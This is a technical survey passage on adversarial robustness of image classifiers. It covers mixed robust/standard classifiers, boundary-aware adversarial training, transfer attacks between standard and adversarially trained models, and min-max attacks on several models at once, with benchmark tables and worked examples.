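Mixing a robust network with a standard one works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the standard network 0.4, and an attacker makes the standard network give "horse" 100% on an image of a frog. If the robust network still gives "frog" 90% and "horse" 10%, the mixture gives "frog" 54% and the attack fails. If the robust network gives them 70% and 30%, the mixture gives "frog" only 42% and the attack succeeds, even though the robust network was right. At these weights, the robust network has to put "frog" ahead of "horse"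 by more than about 67 percentage points.

On an unaltered picture, the standard network can correct the robust one's mistakes. If the picture shows a frog, and the robust network gives "horse" 55% and "frog" 45% while the standard network gives "frog" 100%, the mixture gives "frog" 67%. If the robust network had given "horse" a very high probability, the mixture would still have been wrong.

MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's scores before converting them to probabilities. It chooses the transformation's three settings by trying combinations from a fixed list. The transformation barely changes the accuracy of either network on its own, so the benefit comes from the altered confidence.

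On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench's best entry from 2023, a single network, has 93.27% and 71.07%, so mixing gains about 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy. An earlier mixed classifier, which used an additional trained network to set the weights, had 95.23% and 68.06%. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best single network without an add-on. Mixing there gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. Adding MeanSparse to that single network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.78%, but a tailored attack reduced it to 42.25%.

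A mixed classifier runs two large networks for every picture, and the CIFAR-10 version has about 500 million parameters. Its measured robustness also depends on how well the attack works against the two networks together, as with other add-ons to a robust network. Still, the CIFAR-100 result is good evidence that a single robust network gives up much more clean accuracy than its level of robustness requires.

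### Treating difficult examples differently

Another group of methods changes how training handles images close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL, both from 2021, give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. MMA and HAT instead use smaller perturbations on them, since forcing the network to resist the full attack on these images can make the boundary needlessly complicated.

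Wang and colleagues tested the effect directly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified training pictures that the network mislabels after an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the perturbations on these pictures during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing them on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

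RAAT therefore uses weaker perturbations on boundary samples. It also adds a consistency term, which encourages the network's output to change steadily between nearby pictures. During training, RAAT makes two altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. The network is trained to make its prediction for this blend match its predictions for the two copies before the attack, blended in the same proportions.

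Wang and Liu (2025) propose a related method, RPAT, in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They compared a robust network's scores before and after an attack and found that the scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They infer that the network has learned the difficult pictures too thoroughly, and that training has made it insensitive to perturbations that could have helped to place the boundary. RPAT adds a penalty that makes the scores change in proportion to the perturbation. But the finding may have a simpler explanation. A picture that starts close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to get a new label, so successful attacks would include many small changes.

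Wang and colleagues collected results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, some from the original papers and some from later reruns, so small differences between them mean little. Their own entry adds RAAT to an existing method that averages the weights.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% |
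| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 84.06% | 49.82% |
| RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT, added to an existing method | 82.76% | 51.65% |

GAIRAT and MAIL, which give more weight to images near the decision boundary, have lower clean accuracy and robustness than averaged PGD training. MMA gains two points of clean accuracy but loses almost 13 points of robustness, so reducing perturbations doesn't automatically improve the trade-off either. RAAT is the most robust method in the table, but three other methods have higher clean accuracy than both RAAT and RPAT.

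Wang and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which puts RAAT first. This average weights the two equally, but an operator who expects few attacks would give clean accuracy much more weight. For this reason, *VanillaBench* does not combine the two figures.

In the direct comparison on ResNet-18, RAAT had slightly higher clean accuracy than PGD training (83.7% versus 82.9%) and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack (47.9% versus 46.7%). The standard ResNet-18 that *VanillaBench* uses as a reference reaches 93.0% clean accuracy, so RAAT recovers less than one of the ten points that PGD training lost.

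## Attacks prepared on one model and used on another

Whether a transfer attack works depends on how the surrogate and target models were trained. Adversarially trained models resist most perturbations made on standard models, but are good surrogates for attacking each other.

### Why perturbations transfer

With linear classifiers, transfer depends on the angle between the surrogate's weights u and the target's weights w. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attacker lowers the surrogate's score fastest by moving the input directly against u. The target's score then falls by ε‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between u and w. The perturbation works well if both models weight the inputs similarly, but leaves the target's score unchanged if u and w are at right angles. In deep networks, the gradients of the models' scores with respect to the input take the place of the weights.

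Networks trained on similar pictures often have similar gradients because the same patterns predict the labels. In the shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned useful patterns from perturbations made on another network. But Nakkiran's perturbations, designed to fool a single network, almost never worked on a new one.

The earlier two-input example shows what changes when one model is robust. The standard classifier has weights (10, 1), and the adversarially trained one has weights (0.73, 0.84). The table gives the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label of a point at the centre of class +1.

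| Perturbation computed on | Size needed to fool the standard classifier | Size needed to fool the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| Robust classifier | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The perturbation computed on the standard classifier mostly changes the fragile first input, so it has to be more than five times as large to fool the robust classifier. The perturbation computed on the robust classifier changes both inputs by similar amounts. It therefore shifts the fragile input enough to fool the standard classifier too, while being only slightly larger than a direct attack needs to be.

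With deep networks, an attack can also fit its surrogate too closely to work well on other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than a hundred transfer attacks, mostly computed on a standard ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255. Ten small gradient steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures and VGG-16, another standard network, on 36.5%. A single FGSM step fooled the ResNet-50 less often, on 49.2%, but VGG-16 more often, on 54.6%.

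Momentum reduces this overfitting. At each step, the attack updates a running sum of gradients,

g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and moves the picture by the sign of g, where μ sets how much earlier gradients count. Directions that keep recurring add up, while those that appear only briefly fade. This raised success on VGG-16 to 57.9%. The most successful gradient attack, MEF, samples points around the picture and looks for a region where the loss is both high and flat. It reached 95.3%.

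*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that helps explain why flat regions are useful. The bound uses an adversarial loss that is low when the attack works. Near the adversarial example, the target's expected loss is at most the sum of three terms: the surrogate's loss, a measure of how uneven that loss is nearby, and the largest difference between the two models' losses there. A better search can find a flatter region, but it can't make the models more alike. Adversarial training of the target probably makes them less alike, in which case even a very good search would find few examples that transfer.

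### The four pairings

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, tests all four combinations of standard and adversarially trained surrogates and targets on ImageNet. The researchers used public standard networks and trained robust versions of the same designs with free adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. They chose four small designs as surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger ones as targets:

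- DenseNet201
- ResNet152
- ResNetRS152
- EfficientNet-B7
- EfficientNetV2-L
- MobileNetV3-Large
- NASNetLarge
- ViT-Base/16

The Momentum Integrated Gradient attack averages the gradients from 20 copies of the picture at brightness levels from near black to normal. It multiplies the average by the pixel values and adds momentum. In the researchers' tests on 2,000 pictures, two from each class, its perturbations transferred between convolutional networks and transformers better than those from PGD. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

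The accuracies under attack below are averages over 32 surrogate–target pairs. The clean accuracies are averages of the published figures for the eight targets, and the last column is 1 − R/A.

| Surrogate → target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success on correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |
| Robust → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
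| Standard → robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |

The last column corrects for the robust targets' lower clean accuracy, though it slightly understates the success of transferred perturbations.

With this correction, robust targets appear even more resistant to attacks from standard surrogates. They lost only a quarter of their correct predictions, while standard targets lost more than half. Lower clean accuracy also can't explain the robust-to-robust result, because robust surrogates still reversed four fifths of the robust targets' correct predictions.

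Against robust targets, attacks prepared on the robust version of a surrogate were more effective than those prepared on its standard version in all 32 comparisons. Attacks also worked between convolutional networks and transformers, though less well. Robust convolutional surrogates left robust convolutional targets with 9% accuracy on average and the robust transformer with 19%. The robust transformer surrogate left the robust convolutional targets with 24%. No standard surrogate reduced any robust target's accuracy below 38%.

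Against standard targets, attacks prepared on the robust version of a surrogate lowered accuracy more than those prepared on the standard version in 27 of 32 comparisons. In most of the exceptions, the surrogate and target were closely related networks. For instance, attacks from standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced standard EfficientNet-B7 to 14.35% accuracy, while attacks from robust EfficientNet-B0 reduced it only to 22.90%. Related networks probably share more of the fragile patterns that robust training removes. The surrogate's design also mattered, since attacks from standard EfficientNet-B0 left the eight standard targets with an average accuracy of 22.8%, lower than attacks from three of the four robust surrogates did.

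The researchers attribute the results to the parts of a picture that each network uses. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Robust networks that rely on the same parts of an object would be vulnerable to the same perturbations. This explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures don't measure how much the networks' features overlap.

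The robust-to-robust result shows that publishing a robust model helps attackers fool other robust models, at least when they can make large changes. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails within the limit it was designed for, because the perturbation limit here was 16/255, eight times the one used in training. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack left the eight robust targets with between 6% and 13% accuracy.

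### How robust a surrogate should be

Robust surrogates had already proved useful for targeted attacks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) computed perturbations on ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different ℓ2 limits. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images, 300 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The table shows how often four standard targets predicted the attacker's chosen label. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

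| Surrogate's training | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Adversarially training the surrogate against even very small perturbations can make its attacks transfer much better. Training with an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 almost doubled success against VGG16 and made attacks on the transformer practical. Spread over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit allows each value to change by less than a tenth of one colour step. Success against the convolutional networks fell again with more robust surrogates. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the fragile features that standard targets use, so its perturbations don't change those features.

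*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes the peak as a balance between two effects. Adversarial training smooths the surrogate's loss surface, which helps transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of a standard target, which hurts transfer. A small training limit gives much of the smoothness while keeping the gradients fairly similar.

Later attacks build on this finding. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls slightly robust surrogates an accepted way to make targeted attacks transfer, and combines them with a method that attacks many small regions of the picture as well as the whole. An existing attack prepared on a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of only 0.01 made a Swin transformer predict the chosen label 23.2% of the time, and the new method raised this to 41.6%.

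The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were probably far more robust than the surrogates that work best for attacking standard convolutional models. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 3, while Springer and colleagues' best training limit was 0.1. This excess robustness may explain why robust surrogates raised success against standard targets by only 8 points. However, that experiment used untargeted attacks, for which the best level of surrogate robustness may be different.

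Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks on robust models succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate became more robust. Their targets were networks trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 limit of 3. Examples made on standard surrogates didn't transfer to these networks, even though the perturbations exceeded that limit.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in newer experiments, where attacks transfer more strongly from robust to non-robust systems than in the other direction. It finds that robust classifiers are sensitive in compact regions around meaningful parts of the picture, while the sensitive regions of non-robust classifiers are broader and noisier. So a perturbation made on a non-robust surrogate is likely to change many places that have little effect on a robust target's output.

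The same paper tests defences that clean a picture before classifying it. Perturbations computed through simple blurring filters worked well against similar filters but poorly against cleaners based on diffusion models, which probably removed much of the perturbation. Perturbations computed through a diffusion cleaner had the highest average transfer success rate, 80.4%.

### The transparency study

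A larger study partly contradicts these results. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, from November 2025, covers nine attacks and 181 models, with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Its "defended" models come from RobustBench. For each dataset, the researchers chose three of these as surrogates, the least robust, the median and the most robust, judged by accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' ordinary error rates.

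| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better than standard ones against robust targets. The averages understate the effect because they include a few attacks that hardly worked with any surrogate. On CIFAR-10, for example, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate of defended targets by 3.4 points with undefended surrogates and by 17.2 points with the median defended surrogate.

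The researchers also tested whether attacks succeed more often when prepared on a more robust surrogate. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor in whether an attack succeeds.

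This doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, who used a single network design and varied only its adversarial training, starting from none. The ten CIFAR-10 surrogates had all been defended already, and they also differed in design and training, which could easily hide an effect of robustness. With only ten surrogates, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test can't rule out a moderate one. The AutoAttack score still seems to be a poor guide for an attacker choosing among models that are already robust.

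The two studies do conflict over standard targets. Against these targets, robust surrogates worked slightly better than standard ones in *Defense That Attacks* but much worse in the transparency study. The studies' different perturbation limits could explain the conflict. In the two-input example, attacks from the standard surrogate fool the standard target at a limit of 0.25, while attacks from the robust surrogate fail. At 0.3, both succeed. *Defense That Attacks* allowed changes four times as large as the transparency study did on ImageNet, which made it easier for perturbations from robust surrogates to succeed. The RobustBench models were probably also more robust than the networks trained at 2/255, and too much robustness hurts transfer to standard targets. Neither study reports all four pairings of surrogate and target at several limits, so this explanation still needs testing.

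Results from an attack called LGV are consistent with the idea that a surrogate's robustness affects how well attacks transfer. LGV continues training the surrogate with a high learning rate and without adversarial examples, which probably removes some of its robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of undefended targets to 95%, while no other attack raised it above 33%.

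The perturbation limit also affects whether adversarial training makes a model safer against transferred attacks. At 16/255, attacks prepared on robust surrogates left robust targets less accurate than standard targets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the most successful attack on robust targets raised their error rate to only 29.5%, while attacks prepared on standard surrogates raised the average error rate of standard targets to 77.4%. Adversarial training therefore still protects models substantially near the limits it was designed for, even when the attacker has a robust surrogate.

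Attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target, so the researchers argue that a company may lose security by revealing that its model is defended. They treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a type of surrogate and the company picks a type of target. The table gives the target's error rate on ImageNet under the VNI-FGSM attack.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
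|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company openly uses a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes errors on 36.41% of pictures. If the company instead chooses at random, using an undefended model 21.5% of the time, and keeps its choice secret, neither surrogate causes errors on more than 36.07% of pictures. Secrecy therefore reduces errors by only 0.34 percentage points. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

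These gains are very small, and in this example they come from the undefended models' better clean accuracy. With the defended surrogate, the attack adds 10.6 points of error to the undefended models and 8.1 to the defended ones. The results show more strongly that testing defended models only with undefended surrogates understates the danger. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a defended surrogate added 3.7 times as many errors as the best attack with an undefended one.

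### What "adversarially trained" means in transfer papers

Many papers on transfer attacks report high success against "adversarially trained" models that were never trained against PGD. These models are often Inception networks, an older family of image classifiers, trained with the method that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2017) introduced.

Ensemble adversarial training uses perturbations made on other networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure:

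1. Train several ordinary networks with different settings, and keep their parameters fixed.
2. Use one-step FGSM to perturb each training picture against each of these networks.
3. Add the perturbed pictures to the training set of a new network.

The method relies on transfer, since a perturbation that fools the fixed networks will probably fool the new one too. It reduces the risk of catastrophic overfitting because the new network can't distort gradients that come from other networks. The perturbations also require little enough computation to be practical for ImageNet.

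But the fixed networks stay the same as the new network changes, so training never searches for the new network's current weaknesses. The new network is also trained only on one-step perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that R+FGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step, still gets around the defence. PGD training is much stronger because it runs a multi-step attack against the network's current parameters.

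Two recent papers show how much the choice of target matters. Zhang and colleagues use four Inception networks as their adversarially trained targets, and label three of them as trained with ensemble adversarial training. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* instead uses a target trained with fast adversarial training, which attacks the network being trained. Both papers use a ResNet-50 surrogate, a limit of 16/255 and a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, and both count errors on all the pictures. The table shows the success of four attacks that appear in both papers, although some settings may differ.

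| Attack | Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | Fast adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global momentum initialisation | 17.8% | 9.1% | 40.8% |
| RAP | 19.5% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| FGSRA | 56.7% | 42.3% | 46.6% |
| PGN | 57.5% | 43.5% | 49.0% |

Most of the fast-trained network's errors are probably ordinary mistakes, which would explain why it looks more vulnerable to the weaker attacks. The benchmark doesn't give the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but even the least successful untargeted attack has a "success rate" of 38.4%. If the network misclassifies about 38% of unaltered pictures, PGN changes only about 18% of its correct predictions.

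The same reasoning gives a very different result for the Inception-v3 network. The weakest attack that Zhang and colleagues report has a success rate of 17.0%, so the network's ordinary error rate is probably no higher than that. PGN must then change at least about 49% of the network's correct predictions. The attack is far more effective against ensemble adversarial training, even though the two published figures for PGN, 57.5% and 49.0%, are similar.

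The gap between two attacks also depends on the target model. Replacing global momentum initialisation with PGN raises success by almost 40 points on the Inception-v3 network but by only 8 points on the fast-trained one. An attack that looks like a major advance against "adversarially trained" models can therefore make little difference against a stronger defence.

Ordinary mistakes have little effect on the results of targeted attacks, because a model rarely predicts the chosen wrong label by accident. L2T, the benchmark's most successful targeted attack on standard models, made VGG-16 predict the chosen label for 80.5% of pictures and a Swin transformer do so for 84.3%. It succeeded for only 0.2% of pictures on the fast-trained network, where nearly all the other targeted attacks also stayed below 1%. The exception was OPS, which applies random changes to both the picture and the surrogate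 during the attack and reached 45.2%. Oddly, it reached only 19.7% against the standard VGG-16, so the 45.2% result needs independent confirmation.

The benchmark probably understates what attackers can do to adversarially trained models, because it computes most attacks on a standard ResNet-50. DRA, the most successful untargeted attack on the fast-trained network, first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. It succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 49.0% for PGN. Adversarial training also tends to align a model's gradients with the data, so DRA may give a standard surrogate some of the properties that make robust surrogates effective.

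## Attacks that must fool several models at once

In a multi-model attack, the attacker searches for one perturbation that fools every model in a set. The attacker usually has full access to all the models, unlike in a transfer attack. The task is difficult because a change that fools one model may have little effect on another, and the attacker must fool them all within a single perturbation limit. Joint success is the share of inputs on which the perturbation fools every model.

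### The hardest model sets the limit

Suppose a perturbation method fools model 1 on a share S₁ of the inputs, model 2 on a share S₂, and so on up to model K. An input counts towards joint success J only if all K models fail on it, so

J ≤ min(S₁, …, S_K) ≤ min(1 − R₁, …, 1 − R_K),

where Rᵢ is the robust accuracy of model i at the same limit. The first inequality holds because the overlap of several groups can't be larger than the smallest group. The second holds because an attack on several models can't fool any one of them more often than the best possible attack on that model alone. The bound doesn't depend on how much weight the attacker gives each model.

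One adversarially trained model therefore limits how often the whole attack can succeed. The record CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If the set includes that network, known attacks can fool every model at once on at most 26.3% of pictures, even if all the other models fail on every picture.

Joint success can also be far below this cap. If two models each fail on half the inputs, joint success can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

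The cap protects a system only if the attacker has to fool every model. The attacker has to do this when the system rejects any picture on which its models disagree, although such a system also rejects some unaltered pictures. If two standard models and one robust model decide by majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only the two standard ones.

### Why averaging the losses falls short

The simplest multi-model attack runs PGD on the average of the models' losses, but it can miss a perturbation that would fool all of them.

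Model A is standard and model C is adversarially trained. The attacker spends a share s of the perturbation budget on A and the rest on C. Each model's loss is its margin, which the attacker wants to make negative:

- Margin of A: 1 − 10s
- Margin of C: 0.6 − (1 − s)

Model A is ten times as sensitive as C. Both models are fooled when s is between 0.1 and 0.4.

| Share s spent on A | Margin of A | Margin of C | Average | Larger margin |
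|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | −0.3 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −4.0 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −9.0 | 0.6 | −4.2 | 0.6 |

The average margin is lowest at s = 1, where the attack fools A by a wide margin but does not fool C. A is already fooled just above s = 0.1, but its margin keeps falling ten times as fast as C's rises, so increasing s further still lowers the average. Minimising the larger of the two margins instead gives s = 1.4/11, or about 0.13, which fools both models.

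The imbalance can be much greater in real networks, because adversarially trained models have far smaller gradients than standard ones. When an attacker averages the losses of one standard and one robust network, the standard network's gradient probably determines the direction of change for most pixels.

The attacker can also remove the failure by setting each model's loss to zero whenever its margin is negative. The sum of the two losses is then zero for any s from 0.1 to 0.4 and positive everywhere else. A model that is already fooled has no gradient, so it stops influencing the attack. More generally, if some permitted perturbation fools every model, the sum reaches its minimum of zero there. An attack that starts at s = 0 would stop at exactly 0.1, where A is only on the boundary, so in practice the lower limit on each loss should be slightly below zero.

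Minimising the larger margin can leave every model unfooled when one of them is very robust. Suppose C starts with a margin of 1.2 instead of 0.6, so that even the whole budget can't fool it. The larger margin is then lowest at s = 0.07, where both margins are about 0.27 and the attack fools neither model. Averaging would have fooled A, as would a sum capped slightly below zero. An attacker who would settle for fooling some of the models should therefore not use the worst-case objective in this situation.

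### The min-max attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2021, combine the average and the worst case in one objective:

min over δ of max over w of [ Σ wᵢ fᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖² ].

Here fᵢ(δ) is the attack loss on model i, which is low when the attack works. The weights w₁ to w_K are non-negative and add up to 1. The second term is a regulariser that penalises weights that differ from 1/K. Without it (γ = 0), the maximisation would put all the weight on the model with the highest loss, so the attack would minimise the largest loss. The weight would then jump from model to model as the perturbation changed, and the attack could become unstable. As γ grows, the objective approaches the average loss across the models.

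The attack starts with some perturbation and some weights, and repeats two updates:

1. Keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to δ, take one small step against it, and project δ back into the permitted region.
2. Keep δ fixed and add β · (fᵢ − γ(wᵢ − 1/K)) to each weight, where β is a step size. Then subtract the same number from all the weights and set any negative ones to zero, choosing that number so that the weights again add up to 1.

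In the example with A and C, suppose the attack starts at s = 1 with equal weights, γ = 3 and β = 0.05. The losses are −9 for A and 0.6 for C, so the first weight update gives 0.05 and 0.53. These add up to only 0.58, so the projection raises both by 0.21, to 0.26 and 0.74. The weighted loss is still lowest when the whole budget goes to A, so s stays at 1. The next update changes the weights to 0.06 and 0.94. A's weight is now below 1/11, so the weighted loss falls as s decreases, and the attack begins to move its budget to C.

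The two updates balance at s = 0.35, where both models are fooled. With γ = 4 they would balance at about 0.42, and C would not be fooled, because a strong regulariser brings back the problem with averaging. In an MNIST test in the appendix to *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, γ worked best at around 4, and much smaller or larger values were worse. The best value depends on the scale of the losses, so the MNIST value doesn't apply to the two-model example.

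If the losses are smooth enough, the procedure provably converges to a stationary point, though that point may not be the best perturbation. The convergence rate is proportional to one over the number of iterations. The attack takes 1.31 times as long as running PGD on the average loss.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues attacked four MNIST networks together, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutional filters, and three small convolutional networks. They compared the min-max attack with plain averaging and several other ways of weighting the networks. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack. The last column is calculated from the highest of the four accuracies.

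| Attack | MLP | All-CNN | LeNet | LeNetV2 | Joint success | Cap on joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four losses | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% | 58.90% |
| LeNet and LeNetV2 only | 60.37% | 19.55% | 15.10% | 1.87% | 29.32% | 39.63% |
| Clipped losses | 0.66% | 0.03% | 23.43% | 13.23% | 71.54% | 76.57% |
| Fixed weights, chosen by hand | 1.57% | 0.24% | 17.67% | 13.74% | 74.34% | 82.33% |
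| Fixed weights, from the min-max attack | 10.58% | 0.39% | 9.28% | 10.05% | 77.84% | 89.42% |
| Min-max | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% | 92.61% |

Averaging fooled the MLP and the All-CNN almost every time, but each of the other two networks still classified more than a third of the digits correctly. Compared with averaging, the min-max attack's success rate was about one point lower on the first two networks and about 31 points higher on the other two. Its rate of fooling all four networks at once was within 2.5 points of the limit set by LeNet.

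The min-max attack also raised the average of the four success rates, from 80.7% when averaging the losses to 96.0%. Averaging the losses can do worse on this measure because an attack can improve the average loss by making an already wrong prediction more extreme, which doesn't increase the success rate.

The choice of loss probably made averaging look worse than necessary. Wang and colleagues used the margin-based Carlini–Wagner loss with a confidence setting of 50, so a fooled model keeps influencing the attack until the wrong label leads by 50 score points. Even the clipped version, with a threshold of 40, still very far from zero, raised joint success by 23 points. The researchers don't report a test with a threshold close to zero. Such a threshold works as well as the worst-case objective in the two-model example, so it would have been a harder baseline to beat.

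Attacking only the two hard networks worked worst, because the MLP then kept 60% of its accuracy. Fixed weights also did worse than changing ones, even when they were set to the average weights that the min-max attack had converged to. In the two-model example, the weights that balance the models when γ = 0 are 1/11 for A and 10/11 for C. If the attacker freezes them, the weighted loss is the same for every s, so nothing keeps the attack in the range where both models fail. The best weights may also differ between pictures, which an average would hide.

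Joint success also rose under the other norms. The gains were 8 to 26 percentage points on MNIST and 6 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 with two different sets of four networks. The paper's headline improvements of 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10 are averages of relative increases, so reading them as percentage points overstates the gain.

LeNet and LeNetV2 were hard to fool only in comparison with the other two networks. The appendix to *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* describes ordinary training for every network in these tests, and neither the September 2019 version nor the NeurIPS version reports a multi-model attack on an adversarially trained model. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 88.6% of digits correctly under Square Attack, the strongest single attack in Croce and Hein's test, at the larger limit of 0.3. A joint attack can't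 succeed more often than it fools the most resistant model, so if this network joined the other four, known attacks would probably not fool all five on much more than 12% of digits, however the models were weighted.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to find one perturbation that makes a single model fail on several pictures. Here each weight belongs to a picture instead of a model, and the hardest picture sets the cap. The results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 show what the worst-case objective can cost:

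| Pictures per group | Average success, averaging | Average success, min-max | Joint success, averaging | Joint success, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 92.4% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 55.2% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 79.1% | 22.4% | 30.8% |

With groups of ten pictures, the min-max attack fooled the model on all ten more often but on fewer pictures overall. For GoogLeNet, success on all ten rose from 0.4% to only 2.4%, while average success fell from 59.0% to 45.5%. This resembles the case where C is too robust to fool, and trying to fool both A and C only makes the attack fail on A as well. A set of models that includes a very robust one would probably give similar results.

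### What a large weight reveals

The weights change during the attack, so they show which models limit its success. In the MNIST test, LeNetV2's weight rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack on it stopped improving. The average final weights were 0.54 for LeNet, 0.30 for LeNetV2, and 0.08 each for the MLP and the All-CNN. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) claim that a more robust model always has a larger weight, because its high loss makes it the worst case.

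The two hard networks had the largest weights and kept the most accuracy under attack. But this is partly circular, because a network gets a large weight when the attack's loss on it is high, and its robustness is then judged by its accuracy under the same attack.

The word "always" is also too strong. When the two updates balance in the example with A and C, the weighted gradients cancel, so C, which is a tenth as sensitive as A, gets ten times A's weight. At γ = 0, C's weight is 10/11 whether its starting margin is 0.6 or 1.2, although the attacker can fool C only when the margin is 0.6. Multiplying all of C's scores by ten would make it as sensitive as A and cut its weight to one half, without changing its predictions or the distance to its decision boundary.

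The weights of individual pictures are a more independent test, because the researchers also measured, for each picture separately, the smallest perturbation that changes its label. In one group of five handwritten zeros, all the weight went to the digit that needed the largest ℓ∞ perturbation, 0.199, compared with 0.073 to 0.167 for the others. But the digits that need larger perturbations don't always get more weight. In a group of fours under an ℓ2 limit, one digit needed a perturbation of length 2.03 but had a weight of zero, while another needed only 1.08 and had a weight of 0.65.

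A large weight is therefore a useful sign that a model or picture is limiting a particular attack, but it can't replace a direct measurement of robust accuracy, especially when the models' scores have different scales.

### Attacks without gradients

The min-max attack needs the gradient of every model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, adapt it for an attacker who can only send inputs to the models and read off the losses. The attacker picks q random directions u of length 1 and estimates the gradient of a loss h as the average of

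d · [h(x + μu) − h(x)] / μ · u,

where d is the number of inputs and μ is a very small distance.

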